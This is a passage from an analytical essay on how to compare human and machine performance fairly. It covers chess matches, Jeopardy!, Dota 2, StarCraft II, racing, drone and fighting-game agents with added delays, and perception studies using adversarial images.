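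Fatigue and discouragement are harder to assess. Kasparov played the six games of the match in nine days, and he wrote that the second game left a scar that kept him from his usual concentration. After the last game, he said he had lost his fighting spirit (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). But he was also short of time in the fourth game, where he missed at least one win, and he had chosen unfamiliar openings, so six games are not enough to separate the effects of tiredness from those of poor preparation.

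Schaeffer and Plaat grant that Kasparov had a point in objecting that IBM both entered the computer and paid the officials, but they note that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. IBM turned down the rematch. According to Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, a spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on."

### Kramnik against Deep Fritz (2006)

The 2006 match in Bonn between the world champion Vladimir Kramnik and the program Deep Fritz had rules that met most of Kasparov's demands. ChessPro's *Kramnik* (2006) lists the rules. Kramnik was to receive the final version of the program by 1 October, almost eight weeks before the first game. After that date its maker, ChessBase, could correct errors but not add chess knowledge, and it had to report every change. After each game, the team also had to hand over a printout of the program's evaluations and thinking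 times, which Kasparov had tried and failed to get from IBM.

During play, a second screen showed Kramnik Deep Fritz's opening book. He could see every stored move for the current position, how grandmasters had scored with it and how much weight the program gave it. The arbiter shut the screen down once Deep Fritz began calculating its own moves. The program could look up endgames with five or fewer pieces, but if one appeared on the board, its operator had to tell Kramnik whether it was won, lost or drawn. Kramnik could also adjourn a long game and finish it on another day, which gave him some protection against fatigue.

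Some players thought this still left Kramnik at a disadvantage. In *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today*, Doggers quotes Karpov, who could not understand why Kramnik had accepted unequal conditions. Karpov wanted the program to play without stored openings or endgames, whereas the organisers had chosen to share its knowledge with Kramnik for part of the game. Levon Aronian, another leading grandmaster, said a person could compete only if he had a computer of his own.

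Deep Fritz won 4–2, with two wins and four draws. In the second game, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move. In the sixth, ChessBase (2006) reports, the program's tenth move was new to known tournament play, and Kramnik noticed its decisive 25th move just after making the mistake that allowed it. Neither loss depended on a hidden opening, so Kramnik's access to the program's opening book could not have prevented them. This suggests that by 2006 a champion with the program's information still played less accurately than the program did. Deep Fritz examined about eight million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, so speed does not fully explain the result.

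Nobody played the same match without the concessions, so their effect on the result is unknown. Kramnik's 2002 match against an earlier version of Deep Fritz ended 4–4, but the program improved between the two matches.

### Watson on *Jeopardy!* (2011)

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Over two games, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

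On the quiz show Jeopardy!, the host reads out a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. The buzzers work only after the host has finished reading, when a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early has to wait a fraction of a second before trying again. Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared to the human contestants, and an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, instead of hearing the host and seeing the light. If it was confident enough of an answer by then, a mechanical plunger pressed its button within about a hundredth of a second, whereas people take about a fifth of a second to react to a light.

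Jennings complained afterwards that the player who buzzes fastest usually wins games between good players. IBM replied that Watson had to press a real button like everyone else, and that people could anticipate the signal from the host's rhythm, which Watson could not do. A contestant with perfect timing could beat Watson to the buzzer, but Watson's timing was far more consistent.

Watson received the clues as text, so it did not have to understand speech, and the producers left out clues that depended on pictures or sound. But because Watson could not hear its opponents, it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given.

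The prize money therefore reflects both knowledge and buzzer speed, and speed matters most when the contestants are good, because whoever buzzes first gets to answer a clue that all three know. The show could have measured knowledge separately by having every contestant write down an answer to every clue before anyone buzzed. Watson was still a striking success at answering questions in ordinary language, since buzzing quickly loses money if the answers are wrong.

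### OpenAI Five (2018–2019)

The machine's interface had a larger effect on the result in video games. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls a "hero" with special abilities. OpenAI Five, a team of five programs trained by playing against itself, beat a team of semi-professionals in 2018 and then lost to professionals at that year's world championship event. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

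Canaan and Togelius describe complaints about how the program got its information. It received structured data, including the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, instead of looking at a screen. A person has to click on the units one at a time to get this information. An article in *Motherboard* called this "basically cheating" and compared the program to a team with programmable mice and telepathy.

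OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, a speed people reach only when responding to a simple signal they are waiting for. In a crowded battle, a player has to notice the right event, choose a response and move the mouse to the target, while the program received the event as data and could specify the target directly. The AI researcher Mike Cook observed that, despite the delay, the program interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

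Other complaints concerned the game itself. In early matches the teams could not fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat often decides games, and each player had an indestructible courier to carry items. OpenAI responded by dropping most of these restrictions before its matches with professionals, but it kept a limited pool of heroes. When the program beat OG, the Dota 2 world champion, only 17 of more than 100 heroes were allowed. This limit applied to both sides but did not affect them equally, because OG had years of experience with the missing heroes and the program had trained on exactly the version they played.

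Canaan and Togelius partly defend giving programs structured data instead of pixels. They argue that if only play from pixels counted, no program could make progress at such games until researchers had solved computer vision, and that recognising patterns of pixels is not what we admire in an expert player. That is a good reason to leave vision out of a test of strategy, but it does not justify giving a program the exact health of twenty units at once, because deciding what to look at is part of playing well.

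After the match, OpenAI let the public play the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. It lost 42, but one team beat it ten times in a row. Such a streak would be almost impossible if the program had the same 0.6% chance of losing every game, so the team had probably found a weakness and kept using it. Cook had warned in 2018 that the program might fail in situations that had never come up when it played itself. A win rate against volunteers measures strength against the average opponent, and it can be high even if the program has a fault that a determined opponent will find. Kasparov had six games to look for such a fault in the 1997 machine, and OG had two. The rules of Kramnik's match also gave him almost eight weeks with the program beforehand.

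### AlphaStar and the trouble with average speed (2019)

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and commands dozens of units. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. In those private games, AlphaStar could observe the whole map except areas the game hides from both sides, while a person has to move a camera to see one part at a time. For a live match, DeepMind required AlphaStar to control a camera too, and MaNa won.

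AlphaStar's loss to MaNa when it used a camera view looks like the missing control condition, but it was a single game. The camera version was also new, with about a week of training, and MaNa had learned from five games against related versions. The loss is consistent with the idea that the whole-map view had mattered, but it doesn't show how much.

The other complaint was that AlphaStar controlled its units too quickly and precisely. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that its rate briefly rose above 1,000 during battles.

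Average speed cannot settle this dispute, because two players with the same average can differ greatly in the few seconds that decide a game. Suppose the rules allow 300 actions per minute, and a battle fills the last ten seconds of a minute. A program that makes two actions per second for the first 50 seconds has used 100, which leaves 200 for the battle. It can then fight at 20 actions per second, or 1,200 per minute, without breaking the limit. A person who plays slowly at first cannot then reach that speed. Professionals' averages also include many repeated clicks that only keep their fingers moving, whereas nearly all of the program's actions can be useful and land exactly where intended.

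Huang, whom Canaan and Togelius cite, disagreed with the critics of AlphaStar's speed. He argued that AlphaStar was supposed to help develop methods for real problems, so it was good that it found a strategy that made full use of its advantages. That is a sound answer to whether the program can do the job, but in giving it Huang concedes the critics' point about whether the program had the better strategy.

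DeepMind tightened the limits for the version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* later in 2019. This version had to use a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In the ten-second battle above, it would have been limited to 44 actions instead of 200. It could still make all 22 within one second, and its clicks were still exact. TLO, who was advising DeepMind by then, approved the limits.

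The new version of AlphaStar played on the game's public ladder under hidden names, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players. These games were better evidence than the January matches because AlphaStar faced many opponents, who could not prepare for it. They did not show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals, who belong to the remaining 0.2%.

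### Chess odds matches and the size of the gap

Ordinary matches against today's chess engines give almost no information about how much stronger the engine is, because it wins nearly every game. Odds matches avoid this problem by making the engine start without one or more pieces. If the organisers raise the handicap until the scores are level, the size of the handicap measures the gap in strength.

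In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon convincingly beat the engine Komodo in a rapid match in which it started each game without a knight. He lost only the first game, which he described in *Knight Slays Dragon* as the first official win by an engine over a grandmaster in a rapid game at knight odds. Since then, a group of developers independent of the main Leela Chess Zero project has trained versions of that engine for odds play, and human players have needed larger handicaps.

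| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Human side | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 2–14 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 4½–9½ |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | Joel Benjamin | Won 4½–3½ |
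| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | Players in Jerusalem, 31 games | Lost 9–22 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players of fast chess. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that he was surprised to lose the match at rook odds, especially by such a score. Xiong's win came in a public challenge in March 2026 with a $300 prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, the next rank down, played more than 400 games at this time limit. Apart from Xiong, only one of them came near an even score. Benjamin, the grandmaster who trained Deep Blue, played his match before a major improvement to the engine in February 2025.

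The Jerusalem event of November 2025 shows how to turn a score into a gap. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who scores a share *s* of the points is stronger than the opposition by about

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

points. Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which makes it 155 points stronger than its opponents. They had an average rating of 2166, so it performed at 2321 without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the same figure. It then estimates that in slow games the scores would even out at a rating of about 2400 for rook odds, the level of an international master, and about 2600 for knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster.

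The estimate for rook odds is higher than 2321 because the engine performed better against the titled players, at 2417. The project explains that Leela plays as if its opponents were strong, so it allows early draws that weaker players gladly take. The estimate for knight odds is much less certain because this event included only two games at that handicap. In addition, many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their strength.

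The gap depends heavily on the time limit. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50 in games of about three minutes a side, compared with 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The project puts the difference at about 600 points and suggests that playing at odds widens the usual difference between fast and slow chess, estimated at about 500. But the two groups of opponents were very different, and counting only the titled players in Jerusalem gives a difference of 492 points, no more than the usual estimate.

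Giving the human side more time therefore makes up for much of the machine's advantage, which a single match at one time limit could not have shown. In Jerusalem, the people had other advantages besides the engine's missing rook, because it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. They still had to play almost perfectly to win, and nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine.

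However, the result of a match at rook odds depends on more than chess understanding. The versions specialised for odds play are good at creating complications in which people go wrong under time pressure, and a player needs patience and stamina as well as judgement to turn a winning position into a win. An odds match, like an ordinary one, also doesn't separate judgement from search. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the switch to a specialised network with a tremendous improvement, so part of the progress has been specific to odds play.

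### Games that neither side has seen

People no longer have a chance against the best chess programs on equal terms. Go programs are also far stronger than people in normal play, but they can have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, using a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo. It is less clear how programs compare with people at StarCraft II and Dota 2, because the famous results date from 2019 and came with the restrictions described above. All these programs had practised one game on an enormous scale, so their wins are weak evidence of how well a machine would do at a game that was new to it.

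Togelius and colleagues argued in 2026 that people still had the advantage in unfamiliar video games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that a language model facing an unseen game will meet "almost certain failure". They think well-designed games rely on intuition and common sense, which players bring from years of handling objects and programs have to acquire some other way. They propose testing whether a system can play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person would need.

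Such a test has to define its budget carefully, because the comparison changes depending on whether practice is counted in hours or actions. In one example from the report, a program that learned through a form of artificial curiosity needed about four million key presses to finish a game, which the report equates to 37 hours of continuous play. People usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours, so the program needed roughly four times as many hours of practice. But four million presses in 37 hours is 30 per second. A person who pressed three keys per second for ten hours would make 108,000 presses, so the program needed about 37 times as many actions.

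Togelius and colleagues were describing the language models available at the time, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Google DeepMind had already combined the language model Gemini with a game-playing system, SIMA 2, which can play some three-dimensional games it did not train on.

The proposed test also has a weakness that favours the machine. Popular games have guides, videos and discussions online, so a language model could have learned a great deal about a game it had never played. Testing on unpublished games would avoid this.

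## Experiments that slow or blur the machine

AlphaStar's critics complained about its speed, but a handful of games could not show how much that speed helped. Researchers can measure such an advantage by keeping the program and the task the same, tightening a physical limit in steps, and seeing where the program's lead disappears. They might delay its commands by 50 milliseconds, then 100, then 150. They can also add random errors to what it perceives, or cap how sharply it can turn a wheel.

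This gives an estimate of how much of the lead came from the physical advantage. If the program scores M without the limit and M′ with it, and the best person scores H, the limit has removed a share of the lead equal to

(M − M′) / (M − H)

A share of 0.25 means the program kept three quarters of its lead, and a share above 1 means it fell behind the person. The estimate applies to one limit at one setting. The shares for speed and accuracy need not add up, because a slow player may depend more on accuracy than a fast one.

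### Delay before and after training

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to drive alone against the clock in a racing game known for its realistic car physics. On one track, the fastest of about 52,000 human players completed a lap in 76.062 seconds. The agent took 75.913 seconds, which was 0.149 seconds faster.

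To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated how far a person can move a steering wheel and pedals in one frame of the game, a sixtieth of a second, and limited the agent to that during the test. The limits did not significantly change its lap times. But the pedal limit was loose, since the agent could still move the pedals through 80% of their range in a single frame.

Delay mattered much more. In later tests, the team added a lag to the finished agent. It normally reacted in about 4 milliseconds, while a person takes roughly 200.

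| Added delay | Time lost per lap | Share of the 0.149-second lead removed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 ms | Almost none | Little or none |
| 50 ms | 0.3 seconds | About 2 |
| 100 ms | 1.4 seconds | About 9 |
| 150 ms | More than 6 seconds | More than 40 |

With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the agent would still have been among the ten fastest drivers. At 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest corner and hit the wall.

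The agent had learned to drive a car that responded at once and had no chance to adjust to the delay, so these figures don't prove that it won only because of its reactions. A person might also hit the wall if their car suddenly began responding to the wheel a tenth of a second late.

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) did let their agent adjust. They retrained GT Sophy, a stronger agent for the same game, with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still beat the best human lap. They ran this test on the track where GT Sophy's lead was smallest. In a time trial there, it had beaten the champion Valerio Gallo by 114.249 seconds to 114.466, while on two other tracks it led by more than 1.5 seconds. They did not publish lap times for the delayed versions, so we know only that the share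 was below 1.

The two studies used different agents and tracks, so retraining may not be the whole explanation. It is still a likely one, because almost nothing unexpected happens on an empty track. GT Sophy received its latest steering and pedal positions along with a map of the next six seconds of road, so it could learn to act based on where the car was about to be.

Researchers can add a delay only at test time, which measures how much the finished program relied on its speed, or throughout training, which shows whether a slower program can still win. Retraining gives the fairer comparison with people, who have lived with their own delays since birth. But the retrained program is a new system, and it may have learned to predict in ways the original didn't need to.

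### What the racing tests left out

GT Sophy drove its delayed laps alone and kept its normal reaction time of 23 to 30 milliseconds in every race against people. Four copies of it lost to a team of four leading drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won a rematch by 104 to 52 in October, after the researchers had improved the agent and its training. Other drivers are harder to predict than a track and may brake slightly earlier than predicted, so reaction time could matter more in a race than on solo laps.

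The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a referee requested the delay tests. Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who researches automated race cars, pointed out that, besides the delay, people are less certain of what the car is doing and make small errors in carrying out their intentions, much as basketball players miss free throws.

The team replied that driving isn't a "twitch game". It also argued that people had an offsetting advantage, because they could adjust the controls smoothly 60 times per second while GT Sophy acted only ten times per second. This second argument is weak because Wurman and colleagues had themselves tested rates of up to 60 actions per second and found no substantial gain above ten. The lower rate therefore barely limited GT Sophy and can't make up for an advantage it had elsewhere.

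### Learning to predict an opponent

Retraining helped less in the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, in which players try to knock each other off a platform. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people take more than 200. The researchers could still train fairly strong agents with a delay of two or four frames, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds.

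In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) studied the problem more systematically. They queued each of the agent's commands so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later, and trained a new agent at each delay. Longer delays lowered scores in *Melee* and in five of six Atari games. Results in the sixth, *Ms. Pac-Man*, were mixed.

Learning to act under a delay is hard because the agent has to choose a command for a situation it has not yet seen. That situation depends on all the commands still in the queue. If there are |A| possible commands and the delay is *d* steps, there are |A|^d possible queues, or a million for ten commands and six steps.

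Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second network, P, that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and a command. Starting from the current state s₀, it works through the queued commands a₀, a₁ and so on:

s_{i+1} = P(s_i, a_i)

After *d* steps, the agent has estimated the state in which its new command will take effect, and it chooses the command for that state. The researchers took the idea from human perception. Experiments suggest that people see a moving object where it is about to be, which helps explain how they can catch a baseball despite slow reactions.

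They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom, who ranked 41st internationally.

| Delay | Prediction | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 ms | No | 0 | 6 |
| About 200 ms | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| About 233 ms | Yes | 2 | 5 |

Prediction seems to have helped, but there were few games. If the three wins at the 200-millisecond delay had fallen at random among the 14 games, the agent without prediction would have had about a 15% chance of getting none of them. Games between agents provide better evidence, because an agent that predicted over the whole delay beat agents with partial or no prediction by a wide margin.

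According to Firoiu and colleagues, the 2017 agents, which had no reaction delay, had surpassed human professionals. The delayed agents of 2018 lost to a player outside the world's top 40, even with prediction. This suggests that fast reactions explain much of the earlier agents' lead in *Melee*, although the agents' designs and training also differed. Delay may have hurt the 2018 agents partly because they predicted poorly, since the network treated the opponent as part of the environment and did not model that player's choices separately.

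### Speed and accuracy in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) measured speed and accuracy separately. They trained agents to play a version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. Each game lasted five minutes on a new map, and the agents saw only an image of 84 by 84 pixels.

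The agents played with and against 40 people experienced in such games. On average, an agent took 258 milliseconds from first seeing an opponent to attempting a tag, while people took 559. The agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for people.

To find out how much accuracy mattered, the researchers made trained agents miss more often, without retraining them, and measured their results against a team of scripted bots. When the agents were about as accurate as people, they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. The estimated effect of accuracy therefore depends on the score used, since accuracy could account for nearly all of the agents' advantage in flags but not all of their advantage in wins.

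The researchers also slowed the agents' successful tags. The win rate did not change at average times of up to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds. People needed 627 milliseconds, so these figures do not show how the agents would have done at human speed.

In 2019 DeepMind reported a further test with agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. These agents still outperformed people, and strong human players won only 21% of their games against them. This test is better evidence than the tests with scripted bots, because the agents had adapted to the delay and faced human opponents. But the agents' aim was presumably still better than a person's, since the delay did not add the unsteadiness of a human hand.

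People had a physical advantage of their own, because they saw a sharper image. They made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents. People could also find weaknesses in the agents that were unrelated to speed. Two professional game testers practised on one fixed map for six hours, drew maps of the routes the agents used most, and learned to beat them consistently by avoiding those routes. They won only 25% of games when the map changed each time.

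### Giving the machine a blurred view

GT Sophy received the exact positions of the track's edges and of nearby cars, including those behind it. Later Gran Turismo agents did without it. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) received only a camera view from the car and measurements a real car could make, such as its own speed. It still beat the best human drivers in time trials.

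In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to races with other cars. They reduced the camera image to 64 by 64 pixels, about one five-hundredth of the game's full picture, and hid the rear-view mirror and the on-screen track map. The agent acted ten times per second and could change its steering angle by at most three degrees each time. On a Tokyo track, it started last behind 19 cars controlled by the game's own software. It won by larger margins than a player with several world titles who also started last.

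So an agent can drive at this level without an exact map of the track, and with a far blurrier picture than a person sees. But it had help during training from a second network, which evaluated its driving using the exact positions of the track and the other cars. The agent also received exact readings of its own speed and acceleration throughout.

The comparison with the champion has a different weakness, which is that the agent trained against the same software it faced in the test. The champion could take unlimited practice laps but is unlikely to have raced those opponents as often. The agent and the champion never raced each other, so the result shows only which was better at beating the game's software.

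### Racing drones and table tennis robots

Physical robots make it harder to separate skill from hardware, because the machine's body has limits too. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flew against three human champions through a course of gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

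Drone racers steer from the ground by watching video from a camera on the drone. Swift also relied on an onboard camera, but its camera took only 30 images per second, compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras. Swift also had motion sensors that measured how the drone was turning and accelerating, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. Its delay from sensing to action was about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average about 220. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour travels about five metres in the extra 180 milliseconds.

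Kaufmann and colleagues described these differences but did not race a slowed version of Swift, so the effect of the differences is unknown. Swift took off about 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, roughly a quarter of its half-second lead over the fastest pilot. The rest could come from better flying, quick corrections during the race, or both. Pilots who know the course can also prepare for each gate, so they don't lose the full 220 milliseconds every time.

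In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. It had one forward-facing camera, motion sensors and an onboard computer, so its view was closer to a human pilot's. This setup addresses complaints about extra cameras but not about reaction time.

In table tennis, the machine's hardware can be a handicap. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a robot arm that moved on rails and tracked the ball with cameras around the table. It won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. The human always served, because the robot couldn't. It also struggled with very low balls, partly because it had to avoid hitting the table. Its cameras and motors made it more precise than most amateurs, but its reach and its rules for avoiding collisions prevented it from playing some shots, so a loss to an advanced player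 doesn't prove that it chose its shots badly. Slowing it further would have made the comparison less informative. A better test of its judgement would have counted only balls that both sides could reach.

### Sticky actions

Researchers who use Atari games often add a limit called *sticky actions*. At each frame, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

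Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed sticky actions in 2018 to prevent agents from relying on memorisation, not to imitate human reactions. The Atari games in the standard test software always responded the same way to the same commands, so an agent could score highly by memorising a long list of button presses, without looking at the screen. With sticky actions, the list soon stops matching the game, and the agent has to respond to what is happening.

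Sticky actions are a poor substitute for a human delay. The chance that a command arrives at least *k* frames late is 0.25^k, and the average delay is only a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. A delay of 15 frames, about as long as an average person's reaction time, happens about once in a billion commands. An Atari score with sticky actions is better evidence that the agent responds to the game than a score without them, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the agent needs superhuman reflexes.

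### Choosing a fair limit

Human reaction time is usually given as about 250 milliseconds. One objection to using this figure as a machine's speed limit is that people can anticipate events in some tasks. A racing driver can decide to brake before seeing a corner, and *Jeopardy!* contestants time the buzzer by the host's voice. If a machine cannot predict, a 250-millisecond delay makes it slower than a person at responding to anything the person can foresee.

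The same cap can also be too generous to the machine. Like OpenAI Five's 200 milliseconds, it reflects the speed of simple reactions, and people in Capture the Flag took more than twice as long to attempt a tag. No single cap is therefore fair for a whole game. It would be better to measure how quickly people respond to particular events, then adjust the delay until a retrained machine responds about as quickly.

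Another objection is that equal delay does not produce equal accuracy. A delayed program can still place each command precisely, and the delayed GT Sophy still had an exact map. Experimenters can also add noise. When random errors of up to 2% were added to its observations, the 2020 Gran Turismo agent still beat the fastest human lap. But a machine that passes separate tests of delay and noise may fail when both apply at once. The most convincing experiment would train the machine with all the limits together, then remove them one at a time.

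The third objection is that nobody who uses a machine wants it slowed. The 2020 team argued that slow reactions are a feature of the human body and not part of the challenge of racing. Like Huang's defence of AlphaStar, this argument applies only to the job question. Someone choosing a drone for rescue work should test it at full speed and worry more about conditions such as wind, changing light and less clearly marked gates. Guido de Croon listed these conditions in a commentary on Swift, which Scimex summarises.

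Video games are an exception even in practical use, because a program that wins through superhuman reflexes may be no fun to play against. Fuchs and colleagues note that some racing games secretly give the computer's car a stronger engine so it can keep up with expert players, and that players feel cheated. Sony AI says GT Sophy is now a permanent feature of a game with millions of players, where a human-like limit may help make it a good opponent.

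## Laboratory tests under matched conditions

Delaying a racing program's commands is one way to put a human limit on a machine. Psychologists who study infants and animals make similar adjustments, because a subject may know something and still fail a test of it. Firestone argued in his 2020 article on competence and performance that researchers who compare people with machines should make them too. He called the result a "species-fair" comparison.

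Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they apparently knew that unsupported objects fall.

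The puppet shows exposed hidden knowledge, but a study of a chimpanzee made the animal's failure to learn language more convincing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To rule out that explanation, researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

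Firestone drew three guidelines from recent work on machine vision. Researchers can put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, or give each side the version of the task that suits it. He did not expect any single test to do all three.

Most of this research asks whether machines work as people do, rather than which is better. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *human-level* performance, which matches people's accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which shows similar judgements, doubts and errors. A program could solve mathematical problems at a human level by methods no person would use. The two standards can also conflict. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine common AI tests, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of recognising supportive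 remarks, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a machine that answered as most people do would fail it.

### Altered pictures and a glimpse of 63 milliseconds

*Adversarial images* are designed to make image-recognition networks fail. For example, a slight change to a photograph of a daisy can make a network call it a jaguar. Many researchers took such errors as proof that machines see very differently from people, who may not even notice the change. Firestone objected that some changes are too small for a screen to display, and that the eye blurs others before they reach the brain. A person's failure to react to these changes is therefore not evidence about how the mind processes images.

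Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited both the networks and the people they tested. They gave the networks an artificial retina that blurred each picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Then they altered pictures to fool ten networks at once and showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. This left the brain little time for feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, which the networks also lacked.

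Participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. They made more mistakes on altered pictures than on the originals, but any added noise might have that effect. The researchers therefore included pictures with the same alteration added upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People clearly made more mistakes with the upright alteration than with the inverted one for cats and dogs and for two vegetables, but the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. Only 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs did worse with the upright alteration.

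In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people had to answer cat or dog when shown an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the intended animal more often than chance, which is better evidence that the alteration carried some meaning for them.

The alterations were large enough for people to notice. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) raised the possibility that the alterations had simply hidden useful details. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

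The follow-up used much smaller alterations, some of which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. The picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the researchers had altered one version toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They asked which version looked more like a cat. People agreed with the networks slightly more often than chance, and similar experiments gave similar results.

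So people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns. In the networks, the patterns overrode the obvious content of the picture, but they shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points, and only when that content could not guide the choice.

### When people get the machine's answer options

A network that can only choose from a fixed list of labels has to give a strange image the nearest one, which might be "crossword puzzle", even if "grey bars on a swirling background" would describe it better. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people under a similar constraint. They showed 200 people 48 meaningless-looking images that a network had confidently labelled, and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time.

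In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that two matches were enough to count as above chance, because someone guessing blindly would match the machine on one image out of 48 on average. The average participant matched it on about five images, or 10%, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

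Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternatives to the network's label. They took ten of the images and offered people four labels for each. The network had labelled one image, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. The alternatives for that image were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", because pictures of these can also contain such a curve. With plausible alternatives like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99% confidence.

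The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concludes that people and machines share "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the features they use. That is still defensible for a few images, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence. For most of the others, people seem to have made educated guesses from colour or shape. Giving people a short list of labels was reasonable, but choosing between two labels is a very loose match for the machine's choice among a thousand, and the result depended largely on which wrong answers were offered.

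### Five checks, and a failure that did not last

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) proposes a checklist for researchers. It recommends that they isolate the property they think explains a difference and align the testing conditions for humans and machines. They should also check whether a mechanism is necessary for the task or only one way of doing it, test whether their conclusion holds in other settings, and watch for bias from their own human point of view.

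That bias can make a high score look more impressive than it is. Funke and colleagues asked people and a network whether a picture contained a closed shape. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people who saw white lines instead of black ones still scored 91%.

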